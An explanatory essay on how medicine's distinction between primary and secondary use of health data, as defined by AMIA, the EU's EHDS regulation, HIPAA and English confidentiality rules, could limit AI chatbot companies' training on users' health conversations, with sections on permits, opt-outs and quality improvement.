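# Primary and secondary use of health data as a model for limiting AI training on sensitive conversations

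## What primary and secondary use of health data mean

Primary use of health data means using a person's health information to care for that person. Secondary use means using the same information for any other purpose, such as research, planning, product development or marketing. A doctor who reads a blood result to adjust a prescription makes primary use of it. A researcher who pools the result with thousands of others to study a drug makes secondary use of it, as does a company that searches the pool for likely customers. Under health law and medical ethics, a doctor can usually rely on the patient's unspoken agreement to use the information for care, but most other uses need further authorization, such as a signed form, a statute or a permit from a public authority.

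People now also share health information with AI chatbots. The companies that run them can use those conversations to train later models, and most of these companies are not covered by the rules that bind doctors and hospitals. One way to limit them would be to apply medicine's distinction between primary and secondary use. A company could use a health conversation to answer the person who wrote it, but would need separate permission for any other use. How well this would work depends on exactly where primary use ends, and the people who defined the distinction don't fully agree on that.

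### Where the definitions part company

In April 2006 the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work on computing in medicine, gathered 36 experts near Washington to discuss the reuse of patient data. They soon found that they needed a shared vocabulary, and *Toward a National Framework for the Secondary Use of Health Data* (Safran, Bloomrosen and colleagues, 2007) reports their working definitions. Primary use is the use of personal health information by the organisation that produced or acquired it while giving an individual "real-time, direct care". Secondary use is "non-direct care use", and the panel's examples include research, quality measurement, public health, payment, accreditation, marketing and "strictly commercial activities". In July 2007 Labkoff, Bloomrosen and Safran told a US government advisory committee, in *Toward a National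 Framework on Secondary Use of Health Data* (2007), that secondary use was "everything else".

The European Union has written the distinction into law in the European Health Data Space (EHDS), Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which sets common rules for electronic health records and the reuse of their contents. Article 2, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), defines primary use as processing a person's electronic health data to provide healthcare that will "assess, maintain or restore" that person's health. This includes prescriptions, the supply of medicines and devices, and "relevant social, administrative or reimbursement services". Secondary use means processing the data for the purposes in Chapter IV, other than the purposes for which they were originally collected or produced. The regulation came into force in March 2025 and applies generally from 26 March 2027,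 with further parts following from 2029, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025).

The line between primary and secondary use depends partly on convention. An insurer that reads a scan report to pay for the scan is making secondary use of it under the AMIA definition and primary use under the EHDS definition. *Possibilities for secondary data use of electronic health records with WiseSpace de-identification*, which compares the two definitions, also counts healthcare operations, the running of the service, as primary use. There is a case for classifying payment either way, because the patient would not get the scan without it, but the claims office is not treating her.

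The AMIA panel treated any use beyond care as secondary, while EU legislators listed the purposes that count: public health, policymaking, official statistics, teaching, health research, and better care for other patients. The research entry, in Article 53, includes the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems. EU law therefore already classes training a model on health records as secondary use, even when the product is a medical device that will eventually help patients. The entry on better care covers improvements based on "the electronic health data of other natural persons". A clinic that studies one woman's record to treat the next woman better is therefore making secondary use of it, even though the work is medical and worthwhile, because the care is for someone else. Article 54 prohibits certain purposes, including advertising and marketing.

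Sources also disagree, less visibly, about the test for secondary use. Labkoff and colleagues put two tests on the same slide: a use is secondary if it is not direct care, and a use is secondary if it departs from the original purpose of collection. The two tests give the same result for a hospital record, but not for data first collected outside care. The Open Data Institute's *Digital stethoscope and innovative medical diagnostics*, from a project commissioned by the drug company Roche, counts research trials and people's own tracking in wellness apps as primary purposes alongside clinical care. A trial team's analysis of its own data is therefore primary use under that approach but secondary under the care test. The Norwegian *Guideline for secondary use of health records*, whose intended readers include AI engineers, mixes the two tests, treating direct patient care as the primary use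 and anything beyond the original collection purpose as secondary.

The choice of test matters a lot for chatbots because no clinician collected the conversation. If the original purpose is whatever the collector announces, a company can write "to improve our models" into its terms and present training as part of the original purpose. European data protection law partly addresses this with its compatibility test, which measures how close a new purpose is to the old one. The care test is harder for a company to avoid through its terms of service, because training a model is not care for the person who typed the message.

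The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which heard Labkoff's presentation, urged officials in *Enhancing Protections for Uses of Health Data* (2008) to drop secondary use as an "ill-defined and overly broad term". It recommended naming each use instead, such as reporting communicable diseases to public health authorities. The term survived, and EU law now relies on it. The advice was still sound, because a label that covers both cancer research and unsolicited marketing is little help by itself in deciding which uses to allow.

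### Why medicine draws the line

Doctors promised secrecy long before databases existed. In the Hippocratic Oath, in the translation reprinted in Howard Community College's *Greek Medicine*, the physician swears to keep private what comes to light in patients' lives, "whether in connection with my professional practice or not". That promise covers a husband's drinking noticed on a house call as well as a patient's fever. Doctors who take the modern pledge, the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Geneva* (2017), promise to respect confided secrets even after the patient has died.

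The reason is that a patient has to tell her doctor about her bowels, her moods or her marriage to get the help she needs. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016) states that physicians gather health information to record care and to help them continue it. The patient's agreement to share the information naturally covers those purposes, but it does not obviously cover a stranger's research project, however good, and still less a sales campaign.

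The European Court of Human Rights set out a second argument for confidentiality in Z v. Finland (1997). Finnish prosecutors had obtained a woman's medical records and her doctors' testimony to find out when her husband, on trial for sexual offences, learned that he had HIV. The judges reasoned that without confidentiality people may withhold information needed for their treatment or avoid doctors altogether, endangering themselves and, if they have an infectious disease, others. They still accepted the testimony and the seizure of the records, because the trial court had kept both secret and the case was exceptional, and they were not persuaded that such orders would deter other people from testing. They found violations in the plan to open the file to the public after ten years and in the publication of the woman's identity and condition. The court therefore allowed health data to be used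 for prosecution, a purpose far removed from care, but only under tight safeguards.

Fear of disclosure keeps some patients from telling clinicians everything, but it is probably not the main reason they withhold information. *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns* reports that, in US survey data from 2011 to 2018, about 10.8 per cent of 7,738 women had withheld information from a provider because they worried about the privacy or security of their records. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 US adults online and found that most had kept at least one of seven kinds of relevant information from a clinician. Among the most common reasons were not wanting to be judged and not wanting to hear how harmful a habit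 was. The respondents were not a random sample of the population, so "most" is a rough figure. Still, the finding suggests that people who fear a doctor's disapproval may well tell a chatbot things that no medical record contains, because they have less to fear from a program.

### Purpose, user and permission

People discussing health data often confuse the purpose of a use with who is using the data and what permission the use needs. Under the care test, purpose alone determines whether a use is primary or secondary.

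Secondary use of health data can be permitted without anyone asking the patient. Under the General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* (2017), the guidance that binds UK doctors, a doctor may share information for direct care on implied consent, meaning agreement that can reasonably be inferred without the patient stating it. For other purposes, the doctor should ask for explicit consent before disclosing identifiable information, unless the law requires the disclosure or the public interest justifies it. The guidance classes local clinical audit, in which a care team checks its own results, as a secondary purpose but allows it on implied consent. Under the EHDS, most secondary use will require a permit rather than individual consent, and people will have a right to opt out. Patients can also limit primary use. A UK patient may object to the sharing of information for her own care, and Article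 8 of the EHDS gives people a right to restrict which health professionals see their records.

The same person can make both primary and secondary use of the same data. A family doctor who reads a patient's notes to change a dose is making primary use of them, but searching those notes for a journal article is secondary use. People other than clinicians can also make primary use of health data. The current text of the General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* counts administrative staff who directly support a patient's care as members of the direct care team.

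Which laws apply does depend on who uses the data. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds care providers, insurers, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and their contractors, but not most consumer apps. Safran and colleagues warned in 2007 that people may wrongly believe HIPAA protects their information wherever it goes. NCVHS wanted protections that covered all uses by all users, whether or not HIPAA applied to them. A blood test result is as revealing in a technology company's files as in a hospital's, but in the United States the company may have far fewer legal duties to the patient.

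### What a chatbot stores and what training does

A woman might upload a lab report to a general-purpose chatbot and ask what it means, because one value is outside the normal range. For context, she mentions her depression and her husband's drinking. No clinician is involved, but she is sharing private facts to get help, as patients do.

The company now holds her messages and the replies, which it stores so that she can reopen the conversation. It also holds the lab report she uploaded, and such reports usually include a name, a date of birth and the name of a clinic. If the product has a memory feature, the software may also save short notes about her, such as "has depression", and use them in later conversations. In some products, a note remains after she deletes the conversation it came from. If she had linked her hospital record or her watch, the company would hold that data too.

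To answer her, the company runs a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers called weights. The software gives the model her question, the text of the report and any saved notes, and the model computes a reply one fragment of text at a time. This does not change the weights, so if the company then deleted its stored copies, nothing of her question would remain in the model.

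Training changes the model's weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over enormous quantities of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. Fine-tuning often applies the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers, and the woman's conversation could become one of these pairs. In learning from feedback, people or other models score replies, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If she clicks a thumbs-down button, her rating and the conversation can be used in that stage.

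Answering a user's question uses her data to help her, whereas training uses it to change a model that will answer everybody, whether or not she ever returns. Training is also hard to undo. The company can delete a transcript, but it has no simple way to find and remove her data's effect on the model's weights. A model can also sometimes reproduce specific passages of its training text, a fault that researchers call memorisation.

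### The uses that could follow

That one upload could lead to an answer, a saved memory, a safety review, product statistics, training and a sale. The answer is most like care in its purpose, because the chatbot uses her data to help her with her health, at her request. A lawyer would object that it isn't healthcare under the EHDS, which takes its definition from an earlier directive that limits the word to services by health professionals.

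A saved memory resembles an entry in a patient's notes if it improves the reply to the user's next health question, but much less so if it affects the advice she gets about a job application. Safety review is also hard to classify. Staff or software may read a conversation to check for suicide risk after a mention of depression, which is partly a form of care, or to look for abuse of the company's service. Medicine has the same difficulty, and the General Medical Council puts disclosures for the protection of patients and others in a separate category from both direct care and all other purposes.

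Product statistics, such as a count of how many users upload lab results, look like the figures a hospital compiles for planning. Sale is the use furthest from care. Safran and colleagues noted reports of firms trading identifiable patient data without explicit consent, and the practice partly prompted their call for a national framework. Training is contested because EU legislators put it among the secondary uses for health records, but a company can reply that a better model will serve the same woman the next time she asks. None of the six uses is care for her husband, whose drinking is now recorded on the company's servers although he asked for nothing.

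Which of these uses resemble care closely enough that her request for help covers them, and which resemble secondary use and need separate permission?

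## When health data may be reused without asking the patient

The law often lets someone other than the patient, such as a review board or a public authority, give separate permission to reuse health data. The patient may keep a right to object or have no say. The United States, the European Union and England each divide up the decision differently.

### The United States: signatures, and boards that can waive them

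The HIPAA Privacy Rule forbids the organisations it covers from using or disclosing identifiable health information, with listed exceptions. The largest covers treatment, payment and "health care operations", a broad heading for running the organisation. Others cover a dozen purposes that regulators thought important enough to override the patient's wishes, including reports of infectious disease and child abuse, the work of coroners, and replies to court orders. A clinic does not need a patient's permission to report a case of tuberculosis to the county health department, and must report it even if the patient objects.

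Outside the exceptions, the organisation needs the patient's signed and dated authorisation, which must meet stricter requirements than the forms most people sign in a waiting room. It must describe the information, identify who will disclose and receive it, state the purpose, give an expiry date or event, and explain that the patient can revoke the authorisation. A provider normally cannot make treatment depend on the patient signing.

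Marketing and the sale of records nearly always need the patient's authorisation, and if someone is paying the hospital, the form has to disclose the payment. Psychotherapy notes, which a therapist writes about a counselling session and keeps apart from the main file, have stronger protection than the rest of the record. Almost any use of them needs an authorisation, even when another clinician wants to use them in treating the same patient. The rule allows a clinic to use the notes to train its own student counsellors under supervision. Its drafters apparently regarded learning from a patient's confidences inside the clinic as different from passing them on.

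Research needs the patient's signed authorisation by default, but much research on old records relies on a waiver. An institutional review board, which vets research on people at a hospital or university, can grant one for a particular study. So can a privacy board, a similar committee concerned only with the use of records. Either board must include someone with no tie to the institution. The board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without the identifiable information. To meet the first condition, the researchers need a plan to protect identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and must promise in writing not to reuse the information or pass it on, with narrow exceptions.

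Suppose a team needs 200,000 records to find out whether a blood-pressure drug from the 1990s raised the risk of dementia. Many of the patients have moved or died. Those who would answer a letter probably differ from those who would not, so a study of only the people who signed could give the wrong answer. A board would probably grant the waiver, and HIPAA gives the patients no right to stop the study. A patient can ask the hospital to restrict uses of her record, but the hospital can usually decline. She can also ask for an account of disclosures over the previous six years, which would show that the study received her record or may have received it.

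The waiver conditions do not cover a study's worth or who will profit from it. Review boards weigh a study's worth under separate research-ethics rules, which do not apply to every privately funded project. Some US providers offer their own opt-outs to patients. In *Patients*, a guide to using these opt-outs, Rosenblat (2026) reports that providers often give no instructions, even when they tell patients the choice exists.

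### The European Union: a permit from a public authority

Under the EHDS, a national authority takes the place of the local board. EU Monitor reprints the articles that set out the procedure. Suppose a company wants to train software to detect early eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina.

The hospitals that own the photographs are "health data holders". Each has to send the national health data access body a description of its datasets and check it at least once a year, and the access body publishes the descriptions in a catalogue. The company finds the photographs there and applies for a permit. It has to name the people who will see the data, choose a permitted purpose, explain the benefit it expects, and describe how it will prevent misuse.

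The access body can issue a permit only if the purpose is on the permitted list and the data are necessary and proportionate for it. The company must also have relevant expertise, adequate safeguards and a lawful basis under the GDPR. Some countries will also require an ethical assessment. The access body has three months to decide, the hospitals then have three months to supply the photographs, and the access body normally has another two to prepare them. If everyone took the full time, the company would wait eight months, or fourteen with the extensions the regulation allows.

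The company's staff work with the photographs in a secure processing environment, a computer system controlled by the access body, and the company never gets its own copy. Only people named in the permit can log in, and the system records what they do. The access body supplies anonymised data if that is enough for the project. Otherwise it supplies pseudonymised data, in which each patient's identity is replaced by a code that only the access body or a trusted third party can reverse. Before anything leaves the system, the access body checks that it contains no personal data. That check will be difficult for AI projects, because a trained model may have memorised some of its examples.

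A permit lasts up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once for up to ten more. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing, without identifying anyone. An applicant who needs only figures, such as the share of diabetics with eye damage in each region, can instead make a "health data request" and receive statistics without seeing any records.

A company that re-identifies patients, takes personal data out of the secure environment or uses the data for a banned purpose risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A hospital that fails in its duty to supply data risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent. American privacy law has no close equivalent to the penalty for hospitals, because a HIPAA waiver allows a hospital to share records for research but does not require it to.

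### Permitted and banned purposes

Article 53 lists six purposes for which health data may be reused. Only public bodies and those working for them can apply for data under three of these, which are public health, policymaking and official statistics. Companies can apply under the other three. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), which is not binding, confirms that for-profit firms can do research under Article 53, including training algorithms "that could be used in healthcare".

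Article 53 limits the purposes of such training. The research has to relate to the health or care sectors, contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and clinicians. A company would struggle to qualify if it wanted hospital letters to make a chatbot write more fluently, but it probably could if it wanted them to improve the chatbot's advice on drug interactions and met the other criteria.

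Article 54 lists uses that no permit can cover. Nobody may use the data for advertising or marketing, to refuse people jobs, loans or insurance, or to make other decisions that harm them. Nobody may use the data to develop harmful products either, such as tobacco, weapons and services "designed or modified in such a way that they create addiction". Access bodies may one day have to decide whether that describes a chatbot designed to keep users talking. Because the list of permitted purposes is complete, any purpose missing from it is forbidden, even if Article 54 does not mention it. TEHDAS2, a joint European project drafting guidance for access bodies, interprets the two articles the same way.

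### Consent, opt-out and dates

The permit takes the place of the patient's consent. Member states also may not require individual consent for secondary use under the EHDS, according to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the regulation. They may still add stricter safeguards for some kinds of data, including genetic data, biobank data and data from wellness apps. *The European Health Data Space and the Secondary Use of Data*, a flyer from SPMS, the Portuguese health ministry's shared-services agency, says that others may use citizens' data "with their consent" and then describes a right to object, but the regulation contains only the right to object.

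Under Article 71, anyone can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their mind later. The opt-out applies only to permits that the access body issues afterwards. Data covered by an earlier permit stay in the project, because removing them would change the results and prevent others from checking the analysis. With an extension, a permit can run for twenty years. The opt-out also has no effect if neither the data holder nor the access body can tell which records belong to the person.

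A member state can also pass a law that lets public health bodies, or organisations working for them, use the data of people who have opted out. They may use it only for public health, policymaking, official statistics or research of important public interest, and only if they cannot get the data another way in time. A company developing its own product could not use this override.

None of this is in operation yet. Member states must name their access bodies by 26 March 2027, and the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029 to most data, including health records and data from wellness apps. Genetic data, clinical trials, research cohorts and data on behaviour and social circumstances follow on 26 March 2031. The duty to share also covers data from before these dates, so a blood test from 2026 could end up in a dataset in 2029. Countries outside the EU can join the cross-border network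 from 2035. Much of the practical guidance is still in draft, and *European Health Data Space Regulation and TEHDAS2 lay down a new roadmap* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports more than 750 responses to the latest consultation.

### Would a chatbot company have to share its data?

The definition of a health data holder has two parts. The first concerns the company's business and covers anyone who develops wellness applications or products or services for the health sector. A wellness application is software that its maker intends individuals to use for processing health data, specifically to give information about their health or to deliver care that is not healthcare. A chatbot sold as a way to understand lab results fits that description.

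Under the second part, the company must be a controller, meaning that it decides why and how to process the data, and it must have a right or duty to process personal health data for one of several purposes, including care, research and innovation. Answering a user's question is not legally healthcare unless a health professional is involved, and "care" in the regulation means professional help for people who need assistance with daily life. A company that only answered its users could therefore argue that it pursues none of the listed purposes. That would be hard to argue for a company that also trained on the conversations, since improving a product is innovation in the ordinary sense of the word. On this reading, a company that reserves the right to train is more clearly a data holder, with a duty to let others use the same conversations.

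European officials seem to take the simpler view that makers of wellness apps are data holders. The recitals state this outright, and HIQA's *EHDS Key Duties for Health Data Holders* (2026), from Ireland's health regulator, lists developers of wellness applications without mentioning an exception. The Commission cites fitness-tracker readings that users share with the app's developer as an example of data the duty covers. The duty also covers free text, so a chatbot company could not avoid it just because its data are transcripts.

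The duty also exempts firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, unless a country chooses to include them. It does not cover data that stay on the user's device where the developer cannot see them. A company that runs a chatbot purely on a hospital's behalf is not the holder, because the hospital is the controller. The Commission considers that the duty does not apply to companies with no establishment in the EU, so it may not cover services that American firms run from the United States.

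A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. The word "specifically" in the definition suggests software with a health purpose, but the chatbot's maker intends it for everything from recipes to tax questions. If the same company also sells a health product, it is probably a data holder for that product. The text is unclear about whether the company would then have to share the health questions that people type into the general-purpose chatbot.

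A chatbot company that was a data holder could still train on its own users' conversations without a permit, subject to the GDPR, because the permit procedure applies to people who want data from somebody else. The regulation also does not restrict private contracts for data. A university that wanted the same conversations through an access body would need a permitted purpose, a secure environment and a plan to publish its results.

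### England: implied consent, approval and a national opt-out

English law starts from the common-law duty of confidence, which applies alongside the UK GDPR. Implied consent satisfies that duty when the data is used for direct care.

For other purposes, a hospital without explicit consent, a legal requirement or a strong public interest can still release identifiable records with special approval under regulations from 2002. The approval lifts the duty of confidence for a particular project. The Health Research Authority decides on research and the health secretary on other uses, with advice from a panel of professionals and lay people. Applicants must show that they cannot practicably ask for consent and cannot use anonymised data. The test is much like the American one, except that a national body applies it instead of a committee at the researcher's own institution.

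Patients can refuse many of these uses. Since 2018, the National Data Opt-Out has let people in England stop the use of their confidential information for research and planning. The NHS's *National Data Opt-Out* explains that they can opt out through the NHS App or by phone, email or post. The choice stays on a central list under the patient's NHS number, even after death, unless the patient changes it. *Approval standards and guidelines*, from the public health agency UKHSA, describes how an organisation that holds the data checks this list before releasing them. NHS Digital, which used to run the national data collections, removed the whole record of anyone on the list and told researchers how many patients were missing.

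The opt-out has gaps, some of them deliberate. It does not apply to a patient's own care, to disclosures that the law requires, or to anonymised data. The national register of cancers and rare diseases has its own opt-out. Patients can also register a type 1 opt-out at their GP practice to keep their record from leaving the practice for purposes beyond care. The type 1 opt-out matters for databases such as the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which supplies GP records to researchers. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2026), 2,428 of the UK's 7,660 practices had asked to contribute to the Datalink by April 2026. The practice decides whether to contribute, and a patient who disagrees has to opt out.

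An AI project has already relied on the exception for anonymised data. Researchers trained Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's next medical event, on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. They had access to the records for research on COVID-19, and the National Data Opt-Out did not apply because the records were de-identified. The project stopped in 2025 after GPs' representatives objected that nobody had consulted them. The campaign group medConfidential complains in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers using AI on NHS data are working around patients' choices instead of honouring them. The project's defenders could answer that the rules allow this, and that a model trained on nearly everyone is less likely to fail the patients whom smaller datasets leave out.

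The NHS Federated Data Platform, which uses software from the American company Palantir to bring hospital data together so that staff can run services, has caused a different dispute. The National Data Guardian, the independent adviser on patient confidentiality, originally said in a public statement that the national opt-out did not apply because the NHS used the platform only to support care. In July 2026 the National Data Guardian (2026) removed that passage as outside the statement's scope. A minister has also told the UK Parliament that the opt-out does not currently apply to the platform. Some patients have turned to data protection law instead, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Palantir NHS data platform* that 44,000 people had filed objections under the GDPR by the end of September. Officials classified running services as close enough to care, so patients could not use the national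 opt-out to refuse.

### What people do when silence counts as agreement

Most people never opt out, and the ones who do tend to act together, after bad publicity. England has now seen this several times.

In 2013 NHS England announced care.data, a plan to copy GP records into a central database, link them to hospital records and make them available for research and planning. In early 2014 it sent households a leaflet, which many people did not remember receiving. Doctors and privacy campaigners objected, partly because companies might get access to the data. NHS England paused the scheme in February 2014 and closed it in July 2016, when Fiona Caldicott, then National Data Guardian, published a review that proposed a simpler opt-out. By then about 1.2 million people, roughly 2 per cent of patients, had objected to the national data centre releasing their information. The centre had recorded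 these objections for roughly two years without applying them.

The government tried again in 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research, another central collection of GP records. Kelly reports in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that 107,000 people opted out that May and nearly 1.3 million in June. NHS Digital postponed the scheme. In an August 2026 letter to MPs, the health minister James Frith wrote that the episode had pushed the opt-out rate from below 1 per cent to above 5 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). The starting figure looks too low, because the 1.4 million opt-outs in May and June come to only about 2 per cent of registered patients, and the new service had inherited the objections from the care.data years.

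The rate has barely moved since. It was 5.40 per cent in November 2024, or 3,619,104 people, and 5.62 per cent on 31 May 2026. In the letter, Frith reported about 60,000 more opt-outs over four months in 2026 and blamed media interest in Palantir. That is roughly one person in a thousand, but Frith warned that the government's ten-year plan for the health service might fail if patients stopped sharing data. Who opts out matters more to researchers than how many do, because a small loss can distort a study if it falls mostly on one group. For this reason, Tazare (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, broke the opt-outs down by age, sex, region and local deprivation.

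A low opt-out rate is poor evidence that people approve. In the survey behind Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 36 per cent of respondents did not know that they could opt out, and 27 per cent believed that they had, almost five times the official rate. Type 1 opt-outs, which nobody counts centrally, may explain a little of the difference, but most of these people probably have no opt-out on record. Among respondents comfortable with the use of their own data, 41 per cent said they had opted out. Understanding Patient Data takes this as a sign of "informed caution", but confusion seems at least as likely an explanation. NHS England, reporting on its own public discussions about the choices people should have, called the current arrangements complex and potentially confusing.

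Far more Australians had a national electronic health record once enrolment became the default. The system, now called My Health Record, began in 2012 as opt-in, and after six years about 6 million people had joined, roughly a quarter of the population. The government then announced that everyone would get a record unless they objected by 31 January 2019. About 2.5 million people did, close to 10 per cent, compared with only about 2 per cent in earlier regional trials. The national campaign had coincided with a public row over whether police and insurers could see the records, and Parliament tightened the law before the deadline. The Australian opt-out rate is not directly comparable with the English one, because these people refused to have a record at all, even for their own care. Permission for secondary use is a separate setting.

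*The European Health Data Space* (2026), a study by researchers in Ghent and Amsterdam, reports interviews with 27 experts in 23 European countries between March and August 2024. The European Commission's original proposal for the data space had no opt-out, because officials thought that relying on consent would cost too much, and legislators added one after heavy criticism. Many of the experts welcomed the opt-out as a mark of respect for citizens, and many expected it to produce more representative data than opt-in would, provided that most people stayed in.

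The experts disagreed about how visible the opt-out should be. One argued that the right is meaningless if nobody hears about it, and some wanted a letter sent to every citizen. Another wanted the mechanism to be "not too complicated, not too much in your face either". Some feared that misinformation would set off mass opt-outs, and one described a country where doctors had campaigned against a new record system and more people left than expected. Two-thirds of the experts worked for national health institutes or health data agencies, which need complete data. Their worry about publicity is therefore understandable, but their need for data is also a reason not to leave the design of the opt-out entirely to them. A chatbot company that offers an opt-out from training has a similar incentive not to publicize it, since it loses data whenever a user opts out.

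### Who decides, and what the patient can refuse

| System and use | Who decides | On what ground | What the patient can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: marketing or sale of records | The patient | Signed authorisation | The use itself, with few exceptions; she can also revoke later |
| US: research without a signature | Institutional review board or privacy board | Minimal privacy risk, and the study is impracticable without the waiver and the identifiable data | Nothing by right; she can ask the hospital for a restriction, which it may decline |
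| US: public health and other listed public purposes | Legislators and regulators, with the provider applying the rule | Statute or regulation | Usually nothing |
| EU: secondary use under the EHDS, mostly from 2029 | Health data access body | A permitted purpose, necessary data and adequate safeguards | All future permits, unless national law allows a public-interest override |
| England: direct care | The care team | Implied consent | The sharing of her information, in most cases |
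| England: identifiable data for research or planning, without consent | Health Research Authority or health secretary | Consent is impracticable and anonymised data will not do | Most such uses, through the National Data Opt-Out |
| England: anonymised data | The organisation that holds the data | The data no longer count as confidential patient information | Not covered by the National Data Opt-Out; a type 1 opt-out can keep GP data from leaving the practice |

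## Care, quality improvement and product development

Chatbot developers often describe training as improving the service. Hospitals use similar words for routine work they do on patients' records without asking permission, such as counting infections, checking that staff followed a procedure, or comparing results between wards. This work isn't care for the people in the records, some of whom have gone home or died, and most of it isn't research either. US law has a separate category for it, and a company that wanted to train on health conversations without asking permission would want its training to be included.

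### What counts as running a hospital

HIPAA lets the organisations it covers use identifiable records for "health care operations" without the patient's authorisation. The definition, in *§ 164.501 Definitions* on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, covers quality assessment and improvement, staff review and training, insurance underwriting, legal and audit work, business planning and general management. General management includes handling complaints, raising funds for the hospital and merging with another one. Much of this list would probably surprise a patient who thinks of her record as something between herself and her doctor.

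The category includes only a covered organisation's own operations, and only those related to its work as a provider or insurer. A quality project qualifies only if "generalizable knowledge" is not the primary purpose of any study that comes out of it. The list of permitted activities includes training, but only for "students, trainees, or practitioners" who learn under supervision, and it would be hard to argue that this covers a language model.

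### When improvement becomes research

The phrase "generalizable knowledge" comes from the Common Rule, the US regulation that protects people who take part in federally funded research. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and HIPAA uses the same words. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reprints an exchange from the drafting of the privacy rule, in which commenters asked officials to exclude quality improvement and marketing research by name from the definition of research. Officials preferred to stay consistent with the Common Rule, and the final definition has no such exclusions, so calling a project quality improvement does not determine whether it counts as research.

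Under non-binding guidance from the US health department, HHS, a group of hospitals is not doing research if it adopts a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors and then checks its charts to see whether errors fell. A clinic that introduces an untested treatment may be doing research if it wants both to help its patients and to gather scientific evidence on whether the treatment works. An intention to publish doesn't determine whether work is research, because people also publish accounts of work that isn't research, and some research is never published.

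Neither regulation defines "generalizable". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), people commonly take it to cover findings intended to apply beyond the patients or setting studied. On that reading, a hospital that uses its own records to build a model predicting which of its patients will miss appointments is improving its service. A company that trains a model on the same records and sells it to other hospitals looks much more like a researcher. HIPAA's two definitions can also overlap, because a project designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, but not primarily for that purpose, arguably fits both.

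*Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* reports that UK institutions differ on whether calibrating an AI tool before use, or auditing it afterwards, is research, routine care or something else.

### How lawyers fit AI development into operations

Nahra and Jessani (2023), in *Privacy Concerns at the Intersection of Generative AI and Healthcare*, conclude that the definition of operations is broad enough to "likely permit" a provider to develop generative AI as part of its services. Developing a tool for its own patients is part of running and improving its service, so patients don't have to sign an authorisation. They add that collecting authorisations from everyone in a training set would be extremely difficult or impossible. This difficulty explains why lawyers want the operations route to work, but impracticability is a ground for a research waiver, not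 part of the definition of operations.

A software firm that handles identifiable records for a hospital becomes its contractor under HIPAA. The contractor may use the records only as its contract allows and, as Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* explains, not in ways that would break the privacy rule if the hospital did the same. A contractor with several hospital clients may combine their records, but only for analyses that relate to those hospitals' own operations. For example, it could compare how well a sepsis alarm performs at ten client hospitals, but using the pooled records to build a new alarm and sell it to an eleventh would serve the contractor's own business. Morgan Lewis' *Feeding the Machine* (2026) warns vendors about this kind of product development and adds that calling a use "quality improvement" does not automatically make it permissible.

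Other lawyers are stricter. McNees, a US law firm, counts training as product development, which needs the patient's express consent. Burke (2026) takes a middle position in *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, writing that a vendor's training of a commercial model "will not necessarily fall" under treatment, payment or operations. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that if the work is research, the hospital needs signed authorisations or a board's waiver, and the vendor needs a contract that allows research, which few contracts do.

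Burke also describes *Dinerstein v. Google*, a lawsuit that could have clarified the position. A university hospital had supplied anonymised patient records to Google for building predictive models, and a former patient sued. He argued that Google could identify patients by combining the records with what it knew about them from its own products. The appeals court upheld the dismissal because he had not shown that he was injured or that Google had tried to identify patients. It did not decide whether the hospital should have shared the records.

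A hospital can avoid most of this argument by de-identifying its records. Creating de-identified data is itself on the list of operations, even if only somebody else will use the data, and HIPAA stops applying to the result. An administrative task can therefore turn records into material for almost any product, so the limit to the hospital's own operations is much weaker than it looks. But replacing names with codes is not enough by itself to de-identify records, and a vendor may de-identify them only if its contract allows it. *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, goes beyond the legal minimum and recommends keeping identifiable patient information out of the training of general-purpose models altogether.

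### Should the line between research and care matter?

In *The Research-Treatment Distinction*, Kass, Faden and colleagues (2013) argue that the distinction between research and treatment is a poor guide to which activities need ethical oversight. People expect research to be systematic and to aim at general knowledge, but a hospital that constantly measures its own results may do the same. They also expect research to carry more risk and less benefit than care, to add burdens, and to let a protocol choose the treatment. Yet doctors often prescribe treatments with little evidence behind them, hospitals already follow protocols in ordinary care, and a study comparing two common blood-pressure pills may add hardly any risk. Committees that review only research spend time on some harmless projects and never see some dangerous practices in ordinary care.

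One of the co-authors, Peter Pronovost, had led a programme in Michigan in which intensive care units followed a short checklist when inserting catheters, and bloodstream infections fell by as much as two-thirds. In 2007 federal officials stepped in because the team was also studying whether the programme worked. They decided that it was research and that his university had been wrong to exempt it from review. The checklist's steps, such as washing hands, were already standard advice, and in 2008 the officials accepted that hospitals could go on using the checklist without review.

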